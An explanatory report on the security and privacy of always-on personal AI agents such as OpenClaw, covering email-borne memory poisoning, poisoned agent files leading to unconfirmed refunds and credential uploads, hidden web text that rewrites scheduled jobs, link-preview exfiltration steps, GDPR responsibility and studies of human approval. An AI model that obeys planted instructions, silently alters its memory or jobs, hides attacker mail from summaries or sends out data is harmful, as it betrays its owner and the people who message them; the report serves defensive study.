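Walsh describes one setup and gives no success rate. He also used the agent's logs, which a real attacker could not see, to find out why his first instructions failed. He expects the method to work on other agents with automatic memory, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but has not tested them.

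### Memory attacks with a single email

One email may be enough for an attack. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same team, introduces a benchmark called WhisperBench, in which one hostile email arrives among harmless ones. The email tries to plant a false fact or preference in the agent's memory, and a question in a new session tests whether it worked. An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, gives no hint of this in its visible reply, and answers the later question differently because of it.

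The researchers trained a small model to write the emails, using 52 cases and a simulated agent. They then tested it on 56 new cases, with one email per case and no feedback from the victim. GPT-5.4 and the last three models in the table ran in OpenClaw. The two Claude models ran in an agent the researchers built from Anthropic's developer kit, so the results don't directly measure Claude Code channels.

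| Model | Background check: saved / full success | Owner asks for a check: saved / full success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% / 87.5% | 94.6% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% / 71.4% | 51.8% / 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% / 80.4% | 92.9% / 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% / 91.1% | 89.3% / 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% / 75.0% | 96.4% / 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% / 78.6% | 98.2% / 21.4% |

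Five standard handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, consistent with Walsh's early failures. The high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can train a model for the purpose. Such an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim, because the emails also worked in the background on two other agent programs, NanoClaw (80.4%) and Hermes (82.1%). They still worked when the researchers replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database (85.7%).

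Existing detectors missed many of these attacks. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed about 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed about 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude-based agent.

But the choice of cases makes the rates higher than they would be for arbitrary false memories. The researchers started with 200 candidate memories, inserted each directly into an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. The benchmark also assumes that the email has already reached the inbox, so it doesn't account for spam filters.

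### What a poisoned agent will do

In the heartbeat experiments, a false memory led to a bad recommendation, which the owner might still question. A false memory can also lead the agent to act. *Your Agent, Their Asset* divides the state that an agent keeps between sessions into three classes: knowledge (what it remembers), identity (its persona, its rules and its owner's profile) and capability (its skills).

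The researchers attacked each class on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail and to a test account at Stripe, a payment company. They tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending out a passport scan or refunding every recent payment. They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, running each case five times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

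| What the researchers poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

In one knowledge attack, a false entry in MEMORY.md recorded that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When someone later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded the payments without asking. Without the entry, it had asked for confirmation. In an identity attack, the owner's profile listed the attacker's web address as a backup location, so the agent uploaded credentials there when asked to back them up. It still recognised the credentials as sensitive but treated the destination as approved by the owner.

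The agents also seemed more likely to act on a false claim once it was in memory. Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 80.0% of cases when the claim was in MEMORY.md, compared with 40.0% when it appeared only earlier in the same conversation. The increase was smaller for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 showed almost no difference.

These results are useful for showing how the agent behaves after its memory is poisoned. They provide little evidence of how easily a stranger could poison it, because the researchers planted the false entries by sending prompts over Telegram, which the owner also used to talk to the agent. WhisperBench covers that earlier stage, in which an outsider's email has to get into memory.

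### Standing instructions and scheduled jobs

A false memory has an effect only when it is relevant to what the agent is doing, but an altered instruction or job can act without waiting for a suitable request. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on the heartbeat file in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer.

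In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page got it to run a program that added tasks to HEARTBEAT.md. After that, the agent contacted the researchers' server every 30 minutes, asked for new tasks and carried them out. Starting a new session didn't stop this, because OpenClaw loaded the file into each one. The researchers do not name the model they used, so the demonstration shows how the method works but not how likely it is to succeed. Now that the heartbeat is a scheduled job, an attacker would presumably edit the job instead.

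Walsh's attack ended in a similar way. The agent followed his emailed instructions to change the script behind its hourly summary so that the script forwarded the owner's new mail to the attacker. The agent also changed the job's prompt to leave the attacker's emails out of the summaries. By then the attack no longer depended on the false memory, so the forwarding would have continued even if the owner had deleted every poisoned note.

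Changes like these can also build up gradually. In a laboratory test, the security company Lakera used only Discord messages to shift an agent's stored state over repeated conversations. The agent eventually opened a connection through which an outsider could run commands on the test machine.

### What the owner's absence adds

An owner who is present may notice an odd reply. MiniMax-M2.5 tends to describe its reasoning at length, and the WhisperBench results suggest that this protects its users. When the owner asked for an email check, the model's visible reply revealed the attack in nearly 80% of cases. In background checks, which nobody had requested, the agent was instructed to report only what needed attention. Its visible reply revealed the attack in only about 5% of these checks, although the model saved the false memory about equally often in both settings.

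The email study also tested an owner who routinely asked the agent, in one sentence, what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, full success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request made the change visible to the owner, who still had to read the reply and correct the file before the agent used it. The request was less effective with Sonnet 4.6, where full success fell from 48.2% to 23.2%.

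A warning can also reach the owner and do no good. Walsh, playing the victim, received the agent's reports of suspicious emails. The agent seemed to have handled them properly, so he deleted the emails and did nothing else, which left the notes in place.

Events also pile up while the owner is away, and the agent may then handle several together. This sometimes works against the attacker. A false post had much less effect among 19 harmless ones, and the agent in the public email challenge became suspicious when a batch began with obvious attacks. But a backlog also lets an attacker repeat a claim, and repetition moved Walsh's false facts into long-term memory. The agent could mistake several unremarkable messages from different accounts for confirmation. If it then acts on the whole batch, the owner may struggle to tell which message was responsible.

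The harm continues while the owner is away. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 63 hours, long enough for 126 heartbeats. With HiddenLayer's altered file, the agent could have fetched and carried out new orders at each one. Walsh's altered script would have sent the attacker every email that arrived over the weekend. The harm may continue even after the owner returns, because the script kept working silently and the agent had stopped mentioning the attacker's messages.

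None of these studies measured how long owners take to notice a poisoned memory or job. They tested whether the change was visible when it happened and whether it affected a later session, which in an experiment may start only minutes later. WhisperBench also does not cover what happens to a false memory over weeks of ordinary use.

Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog post by Grith, which says that in the Cline incident an attacker opened a hostile issue on 28 January, 20 days before the unauthorised release. Khan was less sure that the intruder had come in this way. Even if Grith is right, 20 days is only the delay before one attack had a public effect.

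### Remedies for poisoned memory

A fresh session for each event keeps hostile text out of the owner's conversation, but it doesn't protect memory files that all sessions share. Some remedies for those files act when the agent writes an entry, some when it uses one, and some after an attack.

Labeling each entry with its source would have helped against Walsh's attack. The note about moving business mail would have included the address of the stranger who suggested it, and the owner could have searched for everything else from that address. But the labels have to be kept every time entries are summarized. If the agent combines the owner's words with a stranger's email, the result should count as untrusted, as Walsh recommends. A label is only text, so the model can ignore it unless ordinary code enforces a rule. Zhang and colleagues also propose source labels in the heartbeat study, but they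 tested none of their proposed remedies.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw can now quarantine memory files and records the time and session of each file's last tracked write. OpenClaw says the record keeps only the latest write, so it may identify a later session than the one that caused the quarantine. On its own, this record can't show which email led to a particular line in a memory file.

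The evidence is stronger for having the owner review changes before the agent saves them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested instructing the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its files and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that protecting the files this way largely stops the agent from learning.

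That conclusion seems too strong. The agent was supposed to wait for the owner's answer, but apparently no owner answered in the test. With a responsive owner, most of the legitimate changes would probably have gone through, though the owner would have had to spend time answering. For when the owner is away, Walsh suggests a queue in which new memories have no effect until the owner approves them. The agent can keep working in the meantime. The queue also leaves the decision to the owner, who knows whether an unfamiliar address is theirs, which no model can tell from an email.

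Instructing the model isn't enough to enforce the review. On Sonnet 4.5, 16.8% of the malicious changes still got through. MITRE also notes that third-party skills can write directly to OpenClaw's memory, so the model may never see the change. A reliable review queue would have to control access to the files themselves.

The agent can also check a memory before acting on it. The same researchers tested a skill that gives the agent a checklist, including whether an action follows from a clear instruction by the owner or only from stored notes and habits. When someone loaded the skill at the start of a session with Sonnet 4.5, the success rate of knowledge attacks fell from 89.2% to 17.5% and that of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%. When the skill was only installed, the agent didn't use it on its own, and the rates were still 71.7% and 76.2%.

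Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm, but attackers often most want to plant the kinds of entries that owners want to keep. The small add-on project claw-stack, for example, deletes nothing. Facts about tasks expire after 7 days and facts about agents after 30, and a model then summarises them into "lessons" and archives them. Personal facts never expire. A claim that the attacker's address belongs to the owner would probably count as personal and so remain indefinitely, and the summaries could preserve other false claims.

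Read-only files are a better remedy for standing instructions and scripts, which change less often than memories. McCauley and colleagues borrow the operating-system security rule that a program can't modify the instructions it is executing. Under this rule, an agent could read its standing instructions, but the owner would have to approve any change. This would stop a hostile email from rewriting a job, but the owner would lose the convenience of adjusting it by chat.

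If an attack gets through, the owner can restore earlier versions of the files. Walsh recommends keeping them in git, a program that records every change, which also makes regular reviews quicker because the owner reads only what is new. But it may be hard to establish when the first hostile message arrived, and therefore how far back to go. Restoring a version from before that message also removes everything useful the agent has learned since.

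The order of the clean-up also matters. A job that is still running can alter a file the owner has just restored, and daily notes left in place can put the same claim back into MEMORY.md. The owner should therefore stop the scheduled jobs first, then restore the instructions, scripts and all the memory files, and then start a new session. The owner must also remove the hostile message from the inbox before the jobs resume, or the next check may read it again.

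## Whose private data is exposed, and to whom?

An always-on agent handles private information about its owner, people who write to the owner, and members of any group chat it has joined, but only the owner chose to use it. Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to the owner's digital life, much of which consists of messages from other people. Their information can reach the wrong person through an attack or when the agent is only doing what somebody asked.

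### Where one message ends up

Suppose Alice sends a friend a WhatsApp message saying she is having an operation next month and wants to keep it quiet. The friend has connected an OpenClaw agent to their account and added Alice's number to the allowlist by hand, so she never received a pairing code, and she doesn't know the agent exists. Her message, or a summary of it, may end up in six places.

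| Place | What it holds | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The message on Alice's phone and on her friend's | Depends on the app's settings and what the two people delete |
| The gateway's session database | The message and any reply from the agent | No time limit for the main session by default |
| Transcript archives | Older conversations, often compressed | No fixed period, though a storage limit can lead to deletion |
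| Daily notes and MEMORY.md | Whatever the agent wrote down | Until the owner or the agent edits the file |
| The model provider | The message, along with the rest of the context | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Other services | Anything the agent put in a tool call, such as a calendar entry | Depends on each service |

The gateway's copies of messages are the easiest to overlook. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, editing or deleting a chat message does not change the gateway's transcript. If Alice deletes her WhatsApp message for both people, it disappears from the chat, but the agent still has it.

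The friend can't easily clear Alice's message either. According to OpenClaw's *The main session*, when an owner resets the conversation, OpenClaw saves the last part of it to the daily notes and keeps the old transcript searchable. Resetting the session to get rid of the message may therefore create another copy. The agent also writes lasting facts into its daily notes before it summarises a long conversation, and it would probably include an operation next month.

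After 30 days without activity, OpenClaw archives most conversations. It deletes sessions created for webhooks and scheduled jobs, which it treats as disposable, so an email that the agent read in a separate session may leave the database sooner than a WhatsApp message in the main session. Disk space is the main limit on old conversations. Each agent's store has a default limit of 10 GB, which holds a great deal of text. If the store exceeds that, OpenClaw copies old history to a compressed archive before removing it from the database.

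OpenClaw has an incognito mode, which keeps a conversation in the computer's memory and deletes it after 24 hours or when the gateway restarts. Only the owner can start an incognito conversation, and only from the gateway's web page, so a message that arrives over WhatsApp can't be part of one. The mode therefore protects the owner's questions but does nothing for Alice. Even in the owner's incognito conversations, the agent can still save information with its tools, and the model provider still processes the text. If the agent runs on OpenAI's Codex, Codex also writes each submitted message to a log on disk, and OpenClaw cannot turn that log off.

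### What end-to-end encryption covers

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption. Alice's phone encrypts the message, and only devices connected to her friend's account can decrypt it, so the company that carries the message can't read it. The protection stops at those devices, and the gateway is now one of them. As Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* explains, the agent needs the decrypted message to do its job, so a more secure messaging app doesn't help.

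Once the gateway has decrypted the message, it stores the readable text in its database and includes it in requests to the model provider. The connection to the provider is normally encrypted too, but the provider decrypts the text because it needs it to run the model. Alice can't tell any of this from her app, which shows the same encryption notice whether or not her friend uses an agent.

If the model runs on the owner's computer, the provider doesn't get a copy of the message, but a small local model may reveal it to a stranger who asks, as happened in Android Authority's test.

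### Contextual integrity

Alice sent her message for somebody to read, so contextual integrity is a better standard than secrecy for judging what an agent does with it. This theory, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows as people would expect from the setting in which they shared it. Judging a flow means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shared it.

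If the agent includes Alice's operation in a morning summary for her friend, it tells the person she confided in, on the terms she set. It breaks those terms if it mentions the operation to a mutual friend, Bob, while explaining why a dinner has moved. A permissions check would not catch this, because the agent was allowed to read Alice's message and write to Bob. The disclosures by Ash and Jarvis in *Agents of Chaos* fail the standard in the same way, because each agent was entitled to read the mailbox but the researcher who asked had no right to its contents.

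Combining harmless facts can also reveal a sensitive one. According to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), Turkey's data protection authority warns that agents may indirectly reveal sensitive information by linking data from different sources. If Alice had written only that she would be away on the 14th, and a shared calendar showed a lift to the hospital that day, the agent could infer that she was going to the hospital. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives "summarize my recent conversations and generate a to-do list" as a typical request. The resulting document would combine what several people said in separate private conversations.

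The answer is less certain for the model provider, because contextual integrity relies on existing expectations, and expectations about personal agents are still forming. People have long accepted that email companies scan messages for spam, and they may come to accept that a friend's assistant reads what they write. An owner can avoid some of this uncertainty by telling people about the agent before they write, so they can choose another way to get in touch.

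### When two people message one agent

Suppose Bob, who is also on the allowlist and knows about the agent, writes to the same number to ask what Alice has been saying. Because direct messages share one session by default, Alice's message is in the context when the model answers Bob. The model may well refuse, especially because Alice asked for discretion, but only the model's judgement prevents it from revealing what she said.

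The dmScope setting controls this. OpenClaw's current documentation still lists the default as "main", the shared session, and includes a warning that Bob could see Alice's private messages.

| Setting | Alice and Bob both write on WhatsApp | Alice switches from WhatsApp to Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| main (default) | One shared session | The same shared session |
| per-peer | Separate sessions | Her own session, if OpenClaw recognises both accounts as hers |
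| per-channel-peer (recommended for several senders) | Separate sessions | A new session, unless the owner links her accounts |
| per-account-channel-peer | Separate sessions, with a further split if the owner runs several accounts on one platform | A new session, unless the owner links her accounts |

Only the default setting puts Alice's message in the model's context when it answers Bob. OpenClaw also has a feature that lets the agent recall material from its other private conversations. This feature is on by default when everyone shares the main session and off by default when the owner separates senders.

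The default suits an agent that only its owner talks to, because the owner can ask something on a phone and continue on a laptop. It becomes a problem when the owner approves a second person, because approval doesn't change the setting. OpenClaw's security audit, a command the owner can run, does recommend separation if it finds several senders.

Even with separate sessions, Bob could learn about the operation in two ways. The sessions share memory files, so if the agent noted the operation in MEMORY.md, the note can reach Bob's session. If the agent can read files or run commands, Bob could also ask it to search the stored transcripts. Separate sessions are therefore enough only for friends who wouldn't look for each other's private information.

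Group chats raise a similar problem for their members. Replies in a group do not draw on transcripts of private conversations, but the main session automatically watches the groups and receives short notices of what happens there, which the agent sees at the next message or heartbeat. By default, the main session can also use tools to look into other sessions on the gateway. If Bob's direct messages go to the main session, he may be able to learn what people said in a group he never joined.

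The members of that room may have agreed to an assistant that answers questions there, but they are less likely to have expected it to report on the room in its owner's private conversation. For a team that shares an agent, OpenClaw recommends a separate machine and accounts used only for business, with no personal Google or Apple account signed in. This also keeps colleagues from accessing the owner's private accounts.

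When somebody tags Anthropic's Claude agent in a team chat thread, Anthropic starts a session for that thread in a temporary sandbox on its own servers rather than on the owner's computer. Colleagues in different threads therefore don't share a session by default. The agent has different access in team channels and in personal direct messages.

### Leaks through link previews

An agent's reply can leak data to an attacker even if it goes only to the owner's private chat, which the attacker can't read. Many chat apps automatically fetch any link in a message to show a title and a picture, and this can carry data out of the chat without anyone clicking. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how.

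1. The attacker hides instructions in something that the agent will read, such as a web page.
2. The instructions get the agent to write a link to the attacker's website, with private data added to the end of the address.
3. The agent posts the link in its reply to the owner.
4. The chat app requests the address to build a preview. The attacker's server records the request and, with it, the data.

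EchoLeak used a similar trick with an image in a browser. With a link preview, the request often comes from the chat company's servers, so blocking unknown websites with a firewall on the owner's machine would not stop it. The owner may notice a strange link in the chat, but by then the data has already been sent.

PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw's default Telegram setup allowed data to leak through link previews. It also ran a public site where people could test their own agents, and one published log contains a preview request with a name and an API key (a secret code that gives access to a paid service). TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected combinations.

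Turning off link previews was already a known fix. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's point that programs posting to Slack can stop it from fetching their links. OpenClaw users can do the same for Telegram with one line in the configuration file. With previews off, the attacker needs the owner to click the link. This is a real improvement, though an owner used to following the agent's links may well click.

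### Stolen files and credentials

An attacker who can read the owner's disk can get private data without going through the agent. Besides transcripts and memory files, OpenClaw's folder can contain the login data for WhatsApp, the credentials for the model provider and the lists of approved senders. A thief with the WhatsApp file could presumably connect to the account and read new messages as they arrive. The sender lists are also sensitive because they show whom the owner trusts.

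OpenClaw warns that any program or user with access to these files can read the transcripts, and its security audit can tighten the files' permissions. Tighter permissions keep out other users of the computer but do little against malware that the owner runs by accident, because it normally has the owner's permissions. OpenClaw can fetch certain tokens from a separate password store, so those need not be in the folder, but the transcripts have to be where the agent can read them.

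Such malware can get in through plug-ins. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned in February 2026 that about a fifth of OpenClaw's available plug-ins appeared to contain malware designed to steal login details or cryptocurrency, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan Horse*. The share among plug-ins that people actually installed may have been much lower. An exposed gateway is another way in, as shown by the researcher who read credentials from other people's control pages.

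Data can also leak from services that agents use, where the owner's file permissions don't protect it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* mentions a report of a misconfigured database that exposed about 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

The AP advises anyone who suspects a leak to replace passwords and API keys immediately. This locks the thief out of the accounts but doesn't undo the theft of the messages. The people who wrote those messages may never learn they were stolen, because only the owner is in a position to tell them.

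### Who is responsible in law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The UK has kept largely the same rules. An agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so it can't take on these duties. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, draws this conclusion in its February 2026 guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD says that the law attributes any processing an agent carries out to whoever deploys the agent and determines its purposes.

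Alice's friend may nevertheless have no duties under the GDPR. The regulation does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", and using an agent to keep up with messages from friends probably qualifies. If so, Alice can't use the GDPR to make her friend delete the transcript. The exemption does not extend to companies that supply the means for household processing, so the model provider still has duties towards her. The OpenClaw Foundation's program runs on the owner's hardware, so the foundation is probably neither a controller nor a processor as long as it never receives the messages.

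The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption did not cover a church volunteer who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a security camera a man had installed to protect his home, because the camera also filmed the street. An agent that publishes information about other people would probably fall outside the exemption for the same reason as the web page. An agent that watches a large group chat full of strangers is harder to classify, though *Ryneš* suggests that protecting one's own interests at home is not enough to qualify.

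The exemption clearly ends when the owner uses the agent for work. If Alice's friend were a physiotherapist and Alice a client, the practice would be the controller, and Alice's health data would have extra protection. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) covers this kind of use. It leaves domestic use aside, but notes that domestic use may also have legal consequences.

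It is harder to tell who is a controller and who is a processor when the agent relies on other companies. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of a worker who asks an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent may then search calendars, query other systems and write to clients, with no human decision at any step. Each outside service that handles the data may be a processor, or a controller in its own right. Badin's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* explains that the AEPD expects the controller to design and document these data flows. This is difficult with an always-on agent, because an incoming message may lead it to use a service that nobody planned for.

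The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also holds organisations responsible for agents that they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. Its January 2026 report identifies risks specific to agents. One is that personal assistants may collect a great deal of personal information in one place, according to techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI*. Another is that organisations may define the purpose of an open-ended agent too broadly. A purpose such as "help with my messages" would allow the agent to do almost anything.

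The Dutch authority, the AP, has given the most direct warning about OpenClaw. It advised people and organisations not to use it or similar agents on systems with sensitive data such as financial records, employee files or identity documents. It also asked parents to check whether their children had installed one. It rejected two likely defences, that the program is open source and that it runs locally, and said that users remain responsible under the GDPR. The AP also wants the EU to clarify that the AI Act covers such agents, so that regulators can keep unsafe ones off the market. A Dutch parliamentary document cites the warning and adds that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does. The AEPD's answer settles legal responsibility for businesses, but someone who receives a damaging message from an agent may still struggle to find out who deployed it.

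Other regulators have mostly addressed the companies that sell agents. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), a director of the ICO, writes that an agent may access a third party's personal information, for instance when it goes through someone's contacts to send invitations. He expects developers to build in privacy from the start. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. It also co-sponsored a resolution on agents that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, adopted in November 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, announced in December that it had been questioning some of them about agents (DPC, 2026).

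Rules for sellers will help people who use a commercial assistant. They have less effect on a free program that owners install and configure themselves, where the defaults and the owner's choices decide what happens to a message. The AEPD's list of measures includes separate memory for different purposes, strict retention periods and the option to turn memory off. By default, OpenClaw uses a shared session and does not reset it automatically, so an organisation would probably have to change both settings. If Alice, as a client, asked the practice to delete her data, someone there would have to search the transcripts, the archives and the agent's notes, and work out which outside services had received a copy.

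## Can the owner supervise the agent from a distance?

An owner can approve an agent's actions from a phone. But in one large test people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and one owner tried to stop her agent from her phone and couldn't. When a permission prompt appears and nobody is at the keyboard, the software running the agent can handle it in four ways.

| Choice | How it works in Claude Code | Main drawback |
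|---|---|---|
| Wait | The session pauses until somebody answers | One prompt on Friday evening can hold up every event until Monday |
| Ask remotely | A channel forwards the prompt to the owner's chat app | The owner may approve without reading, and so may anyone else who controls the account |
| Let software decide | A second model checks the action ("auto mode") | The model allows some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |
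| Proceed | A command-line flag skips most prompts | Most actions run with no check at all |

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while non-interactive runs started in manual mode. In auto mode, the second model settles most questions, so there is usually no prompt to forward to the owner. An owner who wants to make each decision has to switch the session to manual mode.

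### Permission relay in Claude Code channels

Permission relay means forwarding a permission prompt to the owner's chat app and accepting the answer from there. For example, an agent investigating a failed build could ask its owner, who is on a train, for permission to install a missing software library.

1. Claude Code opens the usual prompt in the terminal and generates a request ID of five random letters. It sends the ID to the channel server with a description of the action and a preview of the command.
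2. The channel server posts all this in the owner's chat.
3. The owner replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
4. The channel server checks the sender, recognises the format and passes the verdict to Claude Code. The reply never reaches the model.
5. Claude Code looks for an open request with that ID. If it finds one, it runs or rejects the command.

The prompt also stays open at the terminal, and if a colleague there answers before the owner does, Claude Code uses the colleague's answer and drops the remote request. Each verdict covers a single tool call, so an owner who approves this installation will get another prompt for the next call. A "yes" without the ID goes to the model as a chat message, and the prompt stays open. Relay doesn't cover some questions, such as whether to trust a new project, so the owner can answer those only at the terminal.

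Anthropic tells developers to offer relay only on channels that check the sender, because anyone who can reply can approve commands. The approved channels use one allowlist for both messages and approvals. An owner who adds a colleague to let them ask the agent questions therefore also lets them approve commands, presumably including commands that result from their own questions.

### What the request ID protects against

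The ID uses 25 letters, leaving out "l", which is easy to mistake for other characters. That gives 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs.

The IDs mainly serve to match each answer to the right question. Suppose the owner approves an installation, but the reply is delayed because the owner is in a tunnel. Meanwhile, somebody at the terminal rejects the installation, and the agent requests permission to delete a folder. If the late "yes" carried no ID, it could approve the deletion. Because its ID doesn't match any open request, Claude Code ignores it.

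Two prompts in a session can get the same ID by chance. After *n* prompts, the probability is roughly *n*² / (2 × 9,765,625), or about one in 2,000 for 100 prompts. Once an ID repeats, Claude Code ignores every chat reply that uses it, so the owner has to answer at the terminal.

The ID is also impractical to guess. Someone who could send replies but couldn't see the prompt would have about a one in 10,000 chance of approving the request with 1,000 different guesses.

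An approval ID sent in the chat gives no protection if an attacker has taken over the owner's chat account, because the attacker can read the ID. The attacker can also pose as the owner, ask the agent to upload a private file, and then approve the upload. Asking for approval through a separate app with its own login would be safer, because the attacker would need to break into both accounts.

### What the owner sees on the phone

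Older versions of Claude Code cut the forwarded preview to 200 characters, so the owner could approve a long command after seeing only its beginning. Anthropic has since raised the limit to 3,500 characters for each part of the request. If a part is longer, the owner sees its beginning and end, and how many characters were cut between them.

Before forwarding the text, Claude Code also neutralises invisible characters, characters that reverse the reading direction, and lookalikes of quotation marks and angle brackets. Any of these can make a command look different from what the computer will run.

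The latest change hides credentials in forwarded prompts, because a prompt leaves the owner's machine and may stay in the chat history for years, along with any password or key in the command. Claude Code replaces keys it recognises with a marker, but it can miss secrets without a familiar format, including private-key blocks. It never masks text containing file paths, web addresses or command syntax, because that could hide what the owner is approving. This seems the right priority for an approval request, though it means some secrets will end up in the chat.

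### OpenClaw's default

OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, and defends this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. That makes sense when the owner has just typed the request, since asking them to approve it would add little. The defense is weaker when a webhook or a stranger's email triggered the agent, because the owner may know nothing about the request.

If the owner turns approvals on, OpenClaw ties each one to the exact request. On a paired device (another machine where the gateway can run commands), it stores the prepared command and rejects any later change to the command, its working folder or its session. It refuses any command that would run a script unless it can identify exactly one local file to check. The agent's own configuration tool can't change the approval settings. But OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for what the owner intends and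 recommends a sandbox when the owner needs a strong barrier.

### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article by the company put the figure at 93%. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine plans more carefully than single commands.

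Many users also reduce the number of approval prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned from those approvals could wrongly infer that a tired user had meant to give permission.

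To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own files, so people may be more careful in real use. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing manual prompts. The decline over a session is still worrying for an always-on agent, which may send its owner prompts for weeks.

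An independent experiment found that people were more careful, but far from reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

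| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model, with some actions passed to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They selected "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions referred to them. The model in this experiment referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A good filter therefore offers limited protection if a person can approve whatever it catches. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an owner's confidence is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works.

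Yan recruited some of the rules group later and did not assign them at random, so that comparison is a little less certain. The excess actions also looked helpful, so the results don't show how people would respond to an attack.

The two experiments probably had different results for several reasons. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, while the testers reviewed commands. Real owners, like the testers, rarely see a dangerous action, but developers can change how actions are described to them.

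Poorly worded approval prompts have already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Showing the full command on the phone doesn't solve this, because the owner still can't tell what it will do.

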